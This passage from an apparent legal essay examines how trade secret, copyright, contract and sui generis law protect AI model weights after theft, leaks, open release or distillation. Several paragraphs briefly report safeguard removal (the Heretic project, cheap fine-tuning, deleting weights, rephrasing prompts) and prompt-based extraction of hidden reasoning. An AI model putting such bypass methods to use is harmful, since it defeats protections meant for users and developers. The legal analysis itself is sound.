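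Trade secret protection is weak against reverse engineering, which means studying a product to find out how it works. The American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of a handbook on the Economic Espionage Act, reports that the law uniformly accepts the practice, even when the maker used trade secrets to build the product. The Supreme Court has called it an "essential part of innovation". A buyer who works out a secret from a lawfully purchased program has therefore not stolen it, but the seller may have a contract claim if the licence forbids reverse engineering.

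In the Apple II example, a reader can recover the three instructions from the five bytes, but not what the numbers stood for. Without the programmer's notes, the reader would have to work out from the rest of the program that, say, 2 was the price of an item and 3 was the delivery charge. This is a puzzle for three instructions, but for a million it used to take years, and that effort protected secrets about as well as the law did.

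AI has made reverse engineering much faster. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026) that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. The site decomp.dev announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026), games suit AI agents because software can automatically check the result against the original. An agent can compile its reconstruction, compare the bytes and try again wherever they differ.

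The rebuilt source code lacks the programmers' comments, but a competitor looking for a clever method doesn't need them. More buyers of object code can therefore lawfully discover what it contains, and a court might decide that a method any buyer can recover in a few days is "readily ascertainable" and no longer a secret. Copyright still offers some protection, because under *Franklin* selling copies of the program can infringe even if nothing in it is secret.

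### Silvaco v. Intel

The central issue in *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), a California Court of Appeal decision, was the use of a program without knowledge of its source code. Silvaco made software for designing electronic circuits, including SmartSpice. According to Proskauer's *Cypress Semiconductor Corp. v. Superior Court* (2008), an account of a related case, a former Silvaco employee built Silvaco's secrets into a rival product, DynaSpice, in late 1998. Silvaco sued the rival company, Circuit Semantics, and obtained a judgment in 2003. According to Techdirt's *Software Buyers Not Liable For Trade Secrets In Compiled Source Code* (2010), it then sued companies that had bought DynaSpice, including Intel.

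Intel had only the object code. Sunstein's *Overzealous Trade Secret Plaintiff Gets His Just Desserts* describes Silvaco's argument that the executable program contains the same information as the source code, so anyone who runs it uses the secrets. But Silvaco had admitted that Intel could not get the source code from the object code or exploit its design. The court held that Intel had not acquired or used the secrets, because the object code could not "impart knowledge" of them.

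The judges compared the source code to a recipe, in a passage that The IPKat's *Trade Secrets à la Mode* (2010) quotes. A person who bakes a pie from a recipe uses the recipe, but a person who eats the pie does not, even if the baker stole the recipe.

The decision interprets California's statute and does not bind courts elsewhere. A software company today also might not make the admission that did so much damage to Silvaco's case. If AI can rebuild usable source code from DynaSpice's object code, a buyer of the object code is closer to having the source code than Intel was in 2010. Under the decision, merely running the program would still not count as using the source code.

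### A file that works without being understood

A company can sell a program's object code and keep its source code secret. It can't divide model weights this way, because the numbers it wants to hide are the same numbers the computer uses to run the model. Someone who copies the file can run the whole model immediately without knowing why it works, which the developer often doesn't know either.

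*Silvaco* therefore does little to help a company that obtains a stolen weights file and runs it with its own inference software. Intel ran a program made from the secret, whereas this company would be running the secret itself. A customer who sends questions to that company's chatbot is closer to Intel's position, because the customer benefits from the stolen weights without ever having them.

A defendant is unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody has "knowledge" of billions of numbers in the ordinary sense. One form of misappropriation under the statute is using a secret after acquiring "knowledge" of it by improper means, but the provision on acquiring a trade secret requires only reason to know that it came through improper means, not knowledge of its contents. A thief who loads a stolen customer list into a mailing program without reading it has still used the list. Anyone who has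 the file of weights can also look up any weight in it, which Intel could not do with a line of Silvaco's source code.

Selling a program while keeping its source code secret is an old business model, but the equivalent is much riskier for model weights. A developer that puts a model on its customers' phones gives them the weights file, protected only by encryption and the licence. Customers don't need to decompile the file to get the secret, because weights are not compiled from source code. It is safer for the developer to keep the file on its own servers and sell only the model's outputs.

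### What people have allegedly taken

The best-known American disputes over AI secrets have mostly concerned other things. This table compares three of them with a Chinese case about weights:

| Dispute | Material at issue | Category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. OpenAI* | The code behind xAI's systems and other internal material | Source code and know-how | Dismissed in June 2026 |
| *United States v. Ding* | More than 2,000 pages about Google's AI supercomputers | Chips, networking and data-centre software | Theft convictions stand, appeal pending |
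| *CreateAI v. Bot Auto* | Ways of labelling road data, and the position of sensors | Training methods and vehicle hardware | No temporary injunction |
| *Douyin v. Yiruike* | A model that turns people into animated characters | Weights and architecture | Douyin won |

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 after eight of xAI's engineers and executives left for OpenAI. xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, uploaded its entire source code base to a personal cloud account, and that another copied source code to a personal device. In an earlier suit against Li, xAI said Li had admitted the theft in writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

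Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. In June she dismissed the amended version for good. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she distinguished asking a new hire to talk about past work from encouraging theft. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

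xAI had won an early order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. As Beck Reed Riden points out, that left xAI with no basis for saying that OpenAI had used whatever Li took. California also rejects the theory of inevitable disclosure, under which a court can assume that an employee in a similar new job will use the old employer's secrets.

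Even with evidence that stolen code had reached OpenAI, xAI would have had to show what OpenAI did with it. Training code can influence a model without leaving a recognisable trace in the weights. Courts sometimes infer use from how quickly a defendant developed its product. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a company founded by a former WeRide executive demonstrated advanced self-driving features ten weeks after another employee had left WeRide. An expert said that independent development in that time was impossible, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. That inference is weaker in AI, where several companies release new abilities every few weeks.

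Before a court orders the exchange of evidence, the plaintiff can see only the answers the defendant's model gives, and has to build its case from those answers. Stolen weights would be easier to trace once the court ordered the defendant to hand over the model. An expert could compare the two files number by number, first lining up the hidden units if someone had shuffled them. Even after some further training, the files would usually be much more alike than those of separately trained models. The comparison would fail if the defendant had used the stolen model only to write training examples for a new one.

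### Google's supercomputers and Texas trucks

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, Ding uploaded Google documents to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly involved with two technology companies in China. The documents described Google's specialised AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A company could use this information to build better equipment for training models, but would not get a trained model from it.

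In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding received one year in prison minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

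*CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, which a Texas appeals court decided on 15 September 2026, is the most interesting of the three cases on how the value of AI secrets changes over time. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes how CreateAI developed self-driving trucks using several convolutional neural networks, a type often used for images. These networks required workers to label huge numbers of road pictures by hand, and CreateAI claimed its labelling system as a trade secret. Bot Auto, founded by CreateAI's former chief executive, used a single transformer that needed far less labelling.

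The court upheld the refusal of a temporary injunction. Both companies sorted some things into "red" and "green" classes, but the judges did not think this showed that Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's system, which was much more detailed and of little use for a transformer. The court called an exterior sensor array "no more secret than side-view mirrors" on an ordinary vehicle, and CreateAI had also shown its sensor positions to investors in a public presentation.

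The ruling came at a preliminary stage and had other grounds, including the lack of irreparable harm, so Brown rightly warns against reading it as a rule that outdated technology loses protection. For weights, whether the technology was outdated would depend in practice on whether anyone still wanted the model. Weights are useless in a network with another architecture, but a thief can keep the architecture and run the model as it is.

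Other recent complaints also leave weights out. Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple’s Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI’s Hardware Plans* describes Apple's July 2026 case against OpenAI, which concerns the design and manufacture of hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) describes a suit over 6 million lines of source code. One likely reason is that engineers who leave to build something new have more use for code and methods than for one finished model. Size may also matter, because a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than the transfer of a folder of documents.

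### A Chinese case about the weights themselves

Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, has an effect that turns users into animated characters in real time. Douyin trained the model behind the effect on artists' hand-drawn characters and matching real-life data. Yiruike then launched a similar effect in its app B612, and Douyin sued over the model's architecture and parameters.

The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin against Yiruike on 31 March 2025. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court compared the two companies' models and found their architecture and the data in their convolutional layers nearly identical. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences, and the court concluded that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the judgment as the first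 in China to protect a model's structure and parameters.

Douyin won under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general provision, and not under copyright or the statute's separate article on trade secrets. The judges emphasised the resources Douyin had invested, the commercial advantage the model gave it, and Yiruike's breach of business ethics. After *Feist*, an American court could not award copyright on the basis of investment, and a trade secret claim would need proof of secrecy and improper means. But the comparison of the two models is useful evidence in any jurisdiction, because it shows that a court can identify copied weights without deciding who wrote them or what each one means.

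### Claiming copyright as well

A developer can bring copyright and trade secret claims over the same file. Copyright covers unpublished works, so keeping the file secret doesn't prevent a copyright claim. Federal copyright law overrides state laws that duplicate it, but in *Altai* the Second Circuit allowed for state trade secret claims because they depend on something extra, such as the breach of a duty of confidence. Copyright law doesn't override claims under the federal trade secret statute.

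Copyright registration requires some disclosure. For a long program, the Copyright Office normally asks for the first and last 25 pages of source code, and an applicant can black out trade secrets as long as more remains visible than hidden. If the Office accepted weights on the same terms, with 500 numbers on a page, the deposit for a model with 70 billion weights would contain 25,000 of them, or one in every 2.8 million. Nobody could run the model with so few. However, the Office might register the weights only under its rule of doubt, if at all.

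The explanation that goes with the deposit could reveal much more. To persuade an examiner that people had authored the weights, a developer would have to describe its creative choices, including which texts it selected, how it scored the answers, and what its staff changed along the way. Competitors could apply these training methods to their own models, and the Office's registration records are open to the public. A court can seal such evidence, but a developer that needs to register before it sues may first have to decide how much to tell the Office.

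## What can a developer control once weights are leaked, released or imitated?

Trade secret law protects a weights file only while the file stays secret. A thief or a careless researcher can leak the file, or the developer can publish it. A competitor can also imitate the model without the file, by training another model on its answers. The developer's claims differ in each case, and they depend heavily on whether the defendant promised the developer anything.

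### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to the news article *Runaway LLaMA*, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the entire package, with models of 7 to 65 billion weights. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central copy to delete. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, sites for sharing code and models.

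Meta responded with copyright notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website that promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains is generally not liable for its users' infringement. On 20 March, a contractor for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 in total. The programmer behind llama-dl, shawwn, said in an interview that the download had come from Facebook, not 4chan. The source could matter in a trade secret case, which depends on how the weights got out, but it makes no difference to a copyright notice.

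In its notice, Meta identified LLaMA only by name and the address of a blog post. Meta did not explain which part of the model was a work of authorship or who had written it. Meta also complained of "improper/unauthorized use", although the takedown procedure covers only copyright.

Material removed under such a notice stays down unless the user sends a counter-notice. The site then normally restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complaining company has sued, in which case the company would have to prove its copyright in court. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up on the takedowns as the model spread and users began to contest them. The model's spread alone could explain why Meta gave up, so the decision is only weak evidence that Meta doubted its copyright.

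### When a leak ends secrecy

A developer could also sue over a leak under trade secret law. The closest precedent is the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). Film companies scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS, and equipment makers received the keys only if they agreed to keep them confidential. DeCSS, a program that could unscramble the disks, appeared online on 6 October 1999. The association, which licensed CSS, believed that the program's author had reverse-engineered a licensee's software in breach of its terms. Andrew Bunner read about DeCSS on a news site for programmers and posted it on his website.

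The film industry's lawyers sent 66 demands to websites and internet providers in November, and about 25 sites came down. When the association sued in late December, it had found at least 118 web pages, in 11 states and 11 countries, that posted DeCSS or linked to it. The lawsuit spread the code further, because angry programmers handed out disks at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts. The trial judge still ordered the defendants to stop posting it, reasoning that a refusal would encourage people who stole secrets to post them as widely and quickly as possible.

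In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that an order against disclosing DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, did not violate free speech if trade secret law justified it. The California Court of Appeal then found that trade secret law did not justify the order. A secret can survive a posting so obscure or brief that potential competitors never learn of it, but widespread anonymous posting may destroy it. By early November 1999, news sites were reporting that DeCSS was free to download, and the DVD Copy Control Association had no evidence that CSS, the DVD encryption system, was still secret when Bunner posted the program. Even if it was, an order against further disclosure in January 2000 could no longer have prevented any harm.

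The decision helps people who repeat what is already public, but it doesn't excuse the original taker, who took the information while it was still secret. Someone who steals an unpublished model and posts it could owe damages even though the posting ended the secrecy. A person who downloads the file in the first few hours, knowing it is stolen, also runs a risk, but someone who downloads it a month later, after worldwide news coverage, is probably safe. Neither the statute nor *Bunner* sets a precise point at which the risk ends.

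Weights may stay secret a little longer than DeCSS did. Parts of DeCSS fitted on a T-shirt, whereas the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, so fewer people can copy and host it. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge order the seizure of stolen material without warning the person who has it. Seizure helps only while there are few copies and the developer knows where they are.

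Meta would also have had a problem because it had given the weights to outside researchers, and a promise not to use a model commercially isn't necessarily a promise to keep it secret. A developer in Meta's position would need a confidentiality clause and some evidence that it had checked who received the file. But a leak of the weights doesn't usually reveal the training code or data, so those can remain secret.

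### What a licence grants without copyright

A developer that publishes its weights relies mainly on the licence to control their use. A copyright licence permits acts that would otherwise infringe, such as copying or adapting a work. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, nobody needs that permission. Doubts about copyright in weights extend beyond academia. According to *AI from a legal perspective* (Edge, 2023), the open-source lawyer Van Lindberg told a conference that weights are "simply a pile of numbers".

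For ordinary software, courts distinguish between conditions and covenants in a licence. A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who ignores it infringes the copyright. A covenant is only a promise, and breaking it is a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the terms of an open-source licence could be conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term can be infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Blizzard banned software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, but the ban was a covenant, so players who used such software did not infringe Blizzard's copyright by breaking it.

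Suppose a licence for model weights requires users to attach a notice to every copy and forbids them to generate spam. If copyright covers the weights, sharing them without the notice can be infringement, even by someone who never agreed to the licence. Generating spam would probably be only a breach of contract. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, both terms are contractual promises that bind only the people who agreed to them.

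A click can be enough to make such a promise. Henderson and Lemley explain that US courts generally enforce terms that users must click to accept, as people do when they download Llama, the successor to LLaMA, from its official source. The Ninth Circuit does not enforce terms that merely appear somewhere on a website. Terms displayed near a sign-in button fall between these two cases.

The larger problem is enforcing the licence against people who get the model from someone else. Suppose Ana accepts Meta's terms, downloads the model and uploads it to another site without the terms, and Ben downloads it from there. Meta has a contract with Ana but not with Ben. It would also have trouble objecting to Ana sharing the file, because an open-weight licence normally allows sharing. At most, she broke the licence by leaving out the terms. With ordinary open-source software, Ben would still need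 the copyright owner's permission, so the licence conditions would apply to him.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

Even Ana's promise might not be enforceable, because section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Most courts ask whether the claim requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether the defendant's agreement to the contract counts as that element.

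The developer's best precedent is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a database of telephone listings with a licence that barred commercial use. After *Feist*, copyright probably did not cover the listings, but the Seventh Circuit still enforced the licence. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many other courts have followed this reasoning.

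The Second Circuit took a narrower view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the owners. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was essentially trying to enforce a promise not to copy. A developer with no copyright in its weights would be in a similar position if it sued over copying.

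A federal judge in California, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X (formerly Twitter). X had a licence to those posts but didn't own the copyright. Judge Alsup held that letting X enforce its terms against hundreds of millions of users would create a "private copyright system" that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. He thought it would also nullify fair use and restrict material that Congress had left free. This is conflict preemption, which doesn't depend on the wording of section 301. Henderson and Lemley think the reasoning fits AI companies' terms very well, but other judges don't have to follow a trial court's opinion.

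Copyright law can preempt state-law claims even over things it doesn't protect. According to the 1976 House report, states can't protect a work that falls within copyright's general subject matter but is too unoriginal to qualify. But in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that ideas fall outside that subject matter, so copyright law did not preempt a state-law claim over them. Henderson and Lemley consider the decision wrong. While it stands, a developer suing for breach of contract in that circuit has an incentive to argue that its weights are purely a method and not a literary work, the opposite of what it would argue in a copyright case.

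Whether section 301 preempts a contract term may also depend on what the term requires. A promise to pay usually survives. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing models to be the most likely to be preempted, because they restrict copying and adaptation most directly. A ban on impersonating real people is more likely to survive, since it protects privacy rather than the developer's control over copies.

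### What the licences require

Developers have changed their terms repeatedly. This table compares some of the restrictions on open-weight models:

| Licence | Limits on competing models | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | No use of the model or its output to improve other large language models | Bans illegal and abusive uses |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Meta dropped the Llama 2 ban | Names of models built on it must begin with "Llama" |
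| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | No use of the model or its output to create or improve another foundational model | Gives users any rights in the output |
| Aya Expanse (Cohere) | No commercial use of its output as synthetic data, including for training | Part of a wider list of banned uses |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* bars users from creating fake reviews, impersonating people without consent or presenting the model's output as human work. It also denies some users rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A commenter on the forum page for the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objected that this excludes Europeans. The Initiative itself says open source should mean unrestricted use. The exclusion has full legal force only if Meta owns a right it can withhold.

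ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found no substantive change when Meta updated the web addresses in its Llama licence in August 2026. It also notes that Meta can end the Llama 3 licence for any breach, after which the user must delete the model. That is a serious threat to a business that has accepted the terms and built a product on Llama, but not to Ben, who never agreed to the deletion requirement.

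Trademark law gives a developer some control that doesn't depend on the weights. Meta licenses the name "Llama" only so that users can comply with the naming rule. It could sue a stranger who used the name in a way that misled customers about where a model came from. But trademark law doesn't force anyone to use the name, so a copier can avoid the claim by calling the model something else.

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms on responsible use. But legal threats can work without a lawsuit. The Heretic project makes software that removes safety refusals from open-weight models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's own statement, reports that the project deleted its modified Llama models after receiving the notice. The project also set up a copy of its code repository in Germany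 and planned others. The episode is weak evidence that the licence would hold up in court, because a small project may give way to avoid fighting a large company there, even if it would probably win.

### Why imitation copies no weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The small network from earlier can serve as the teacher. Its file contains the incoming weights 0.5, 1, 2 and −1 and the outgoing weights 3 and −1. Someone who sees only its answers learns that inputs of 2 and 1 give 3, and that inputs of 1 and 1 give 3.5.

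The student is a simpler model that multiplies each of the two inputs by one weight and adds the results. Only the weights −0.5 and 4 fit both answers:

- −0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 3
- −0.5 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 3.5

The student's file has two weights instead of six, and neither appears in the teacher's file. The student also doesn't match the teacher on every input. For inputs of 1 and 3, the teacher's second hidden unit has a negative total, which the network changes to zero, so the teacher outputs 10.5, while the student outputs 11.5. The student would need more examples and a more complex structure to match the teacher in cases like this.

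Copying the answers of a large language model works the same way on a far greater scale. Henderson and Lemley describe how Stanford researchers built a compact model called Alpaca in 2023 by further training Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. Alpaca therefore contained modified weights from Meta but none from OpenAI. Questions can sometimes reveal actual weights, though. Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who worked out the exact values of certain layers of a closed model from its outputs, which is closer to traditional reverse engineering than ordinary distillation is.

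Even a strong copyright in a teacher model's weights would not cover a student model that was trained on the teacher's answers and contains none of those weights. The developer could instead claim copyright in the answers, but companies usually give up any rights in them.

### Claims against an imitator

A developer's most obvious claim is breach of contract, because anyone who distils a closed model through an account has normally accepted the developer's terms. OpenAI's 2023 terms banned using output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's 2024 terms banned using its service to train any AI model. Microsoft's terms banned training that improves another AI service "directly or indirectly". But a competitor that trains on thousands of answers a customer has posted online hasn't agreed to those terms.

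Preemption is also a serious risk here because the developer, like Genius, would be using a contract to stop people copying text it doesn't own. The developer might still win in a circuit that follows *ProCD*. The defendant could then argue that the ban on competition violates antitrust law or public policy, and California voids most noncompete agreements. Even a successful developer might struggle to prove how much of its financial loss was due to the answers rather than the competitor's own work.

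A trade secret claim against an imitator is difficult because reverse engineering is lawful. A model's answers aren't secret from the customer who receives them, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that standard terms can turn lawful reverse engineering into theft. The developer has a better argument if someone uses deceptive prompts to extract something the developer normally hides. OpenAI, for example, has threatened to ban users who try to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Opening accounts under false names could count as misrepresentation, but the developer would still have to identify a secret that the imitator obtained.

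The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits hacking, but courts used to apply it to people who merely broke a website's rules. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person who may use a computer system does not violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. An ordinary customer who trains a model on the answers of a developer's model is therefore unlikely to be liable under the Act. The risk is greater for a company that the developer has shut out, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a company violated the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop.

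The DMCA also bans circumvention, which means bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. A developer could argue that a model's safety training is such a measure. The argument is weak because people can get past that training by rephrasing a question, sometimes by accident, and in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that this is not circumvention. The developer would also need to identify a copyrighted work that the training protects. If it named a novel stored in the weights, it would be supporting authors who are suing AI companies.

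Henderson and Lemley find other claims no more promising. Copyright law generally overrides unfair competition claims based on copying. In California, under *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a developer claiming that mass querying trespassed on its servers would have to show harm to the servers. X's trespass claim against Bright Data went forward in a later round of the case because X alleged server failures. A distiller whose queries look like ordinary traffic would be less vulnerable to such a claim.

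### DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In January 2025, similarities between the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 led to accusations of intellectual property theft. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in breach of OpenAI's policies. On her view, the government might be able to act against DeepSeek without having a contract with it, but this was one commissioner's opinion, not an agency action.

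Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, since AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) reported that the boundary with standard industry practice is unclear. Anthropic would therefore probably do better in court by alleging fraud than by objecting to distillation. Copyright law is less likely to override a claim that someone lied to get an account, because that claim concerns deception rather than copying. Henderson and Lemley also expect claims over bypassed logins to do better than claims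 over the use of a model's answers. Anthropic would still have to connect the accounts to the companies, and a judgment against a company in China could be hard to collect.

### Should these terms be enforceable?

The argument for enforcement is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't close a user's account or take the file back. Technical safeguards are also easy to remove. Henderson and Lemley cite experiments in which researchers removed ChatGPT's safeguards with less than a dollar's worth of additional training, and others in which they removed a model's safeguards by deleting 3 per cent of its weights. After the LLaMA leak, senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg warning of spam, fraud, malware and harassment (U.S. Senate, 2023). When the US government later asked about the risks of open models, Meta cited its acceptable use policy, but if that policy is unenforceable,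 Meta has less control than its answer implied.

Private terms can also restrict conduct that US legislators can't ban. The First Amendment protects much hate speech and disinformation from government restriction, but a company can ask its users to promise not to produce them.

The same power can deter useful work. The Llama 3.2 policy bans circumventing safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who test them in good faith. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users who infringed someone else's rights that "we're going to come find You", while researchers were testing whether models infringed copyright. It later removed the warning. Terms that forbid competition are even harder to defend, because the companies that impose them trained their own models on other people's writing and often say this was fair use.

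Henderson and Lemley would like courts to enforce some narrow terms against misuse, but not terms that ban competition. They worry that companies have more reason to sue competitors than to sue people who generate abusive content. They think legislatures should decide which uses of AI are unlawful. Public enforcement is already possible. In 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make nonconsensual sexual images.

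I find no good answer in contract law to the problem of Ben, who got the model without agreeing to anything.

A statute can bind people who never agreed to a licence as well as those who did. California's AI Transparency Act combines statute and contract by requiring some developers to include a licence term that obliges licensees to keep the hidden markers identifying AI-generated content. A developer that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the Act itself imposes the duty to stop, that duty may survive even if the licence conveys no copyright. But it applies only to licensees, and people who download an unlabelled copy may not count as licensees.

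This table sets out the main claims a developer could bring under US law:

| Claim | Leaked weights | Released weights | Imitated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Takedown notices work until someone contests them, but the claim is weak in court | Weak, so licence conditions bind only as promises | None over the weights, weak over the answers |
| Trade secret | Strong against the taker, weak against people who download the file once it is widely available | None over the weights | Weak, unless the imitator obtained a hidden secret by deception |
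| Contract | Against a leaker who had promised secrecy | Against people who accepted the terms, subject to preemption | Against account holders, subject to preemption |
| Computer access | Against someone who hacked in to take the file | None, because the developer invited the download | Possible against a company that the developer had shut out |
| Anti-circumvention | Weak, because it requires a copyrighted work | None, because there is no barrier to bypass | Weak, because safety training is a poor barrier |
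| Trademark | Against misleading use of the name | Against misleading use of the name | Against misleading use of the name |

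## Would a right made for the purpose fit model weights better?

Copyright probably doesn't cover trained weights, trade secret law stops protecting them once they are public, and a licence binds only the people who accept it. A legislature could close these gaps with a sui generis right, meaning one written for a single kind of subject matter. Congress wrote one for chip layouts in 1984, the year after *Franklin*. Other countries have laws that might cover weights even if nobody counts as their author.

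### The chip statute of 1984

In *Franklin*, Apple claimed copyright in the programs in its chips but not in the chips' design. Manufacturers build a chip in layers, and the pattern of the layers makes the circuit work. The pattern is functional, like the cam in Hersey's dissent, so it fits copyright poorly.

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act protects a "mask work", the series of images that represents the pattern of a chip's layers. In a notice, the U.S. Copyright Office called the new law an "amalgam of patent and copyright principles". The statute, reprinted in the Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, lets the owner forbid others to reproduce the mask work or import or distribute chips that contain it. Protection starts when the owner registers the mask work or first exploits it commercially, whichever is earlier, and runs to the end of the tenth calendar year after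 that. An owner who doesn't apply for registration within two years of first exploiting the mask work loses the protection. On those terms, a right in Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, would last until the end of 2033, but only if Meta had applied by 2025.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Federal Statutory Protection for Mask Works*, the Act covers purely functional patterns unless the chip's function dictates the pattern or leaves only a few workable designs. Weights would pass this test as easily as they pass *Franklin*'s. The standard of originality is also low. A 1984 House report treated a layout as original if its author created it without copying, although the Act excludes designs that are commonplace in the industry.

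But the Act excludes methods of operation in the same words as section 102(b). It also defines the owner as the person who created the layout, or that person's employer. If Congress simply replaced "mask work" with "weights", a copier could argue that no person had created them. Congress would have to state that whoever trains a model owns its weights.

The reverse-engineering exception would also need rewriting. It lets a competitor copy a layout to study its techniques, then use the results in an original layout of its own. According to the House report, honest reverse engineering would leave a "paper trail" of the effort involved. With weights, the difficult case is a competitor that copies a model's file, runs it to produce a million training examples and trains a new model on them. This case is difficult because the new model contains none of the old weights, even though no engineer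 has studied anything to make it.

The chip statute's rule for good-faith buyers would work well for Ben, who downloaded a model without seeing its licence. Someone who buys an infringing chip in good faith owes nothing for units sold before learning of the owner's rights, and only a reasonable royalty for units sold afterwards. A similar rule for weights would bind Ben without his agreement, but he would owe nothing for the period before he learned of the owner's rights. He would also need permission to load the file into memory, like the permission section 117 gives the owner of a copy of a program.

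The Act itself gives weights little protection. A company that builds fixed weights into a chip's circuits could protect the layout, but someone who read the numbers off the chip and saved them to a disk would probably not have copied the layout.

### Are weights a database?

The EU's database right protects a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database, and it doesn't require an author. The Wolters Kluwer post on databases argues that the right covers weights.

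A database is a collection of independent items, arranged systematically, that people can access individually. The items may be numbers. Weights are individually accessible, since software can look up the one in any row and column of a matrix, but their independence is harder to show. In *OPAP* (C-444/02), a case about football fixtures, the EU's Court of Justice required items to keep their value when separated from one another. The date of a match is useful by itself, but nobody can learn anything from the 0.5 in the six-weight network described earlier once it is out of the file.

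The post relies on a later case, *Verlag Esterbauer* (C-490/14), in which the court accepted that a topographical map could be a database. The court judged an extracted item by its value to anyone interested in it, not just to a typical user of the map. On this approach, whole layers seem more likely than single weights to count as items in a database, because engineers sometimes reuse a trained model's layers for another task.

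The larger obstacle is *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (C-203/02). The board, which ran British racing, kept a database that included lists of the horses due to run in each race, and the bookmaker William Hill used some of the data on its website. The Court of Justice held that investment in obtaining contents means resources spent on finding and collecting material that already exists, not on creating it.

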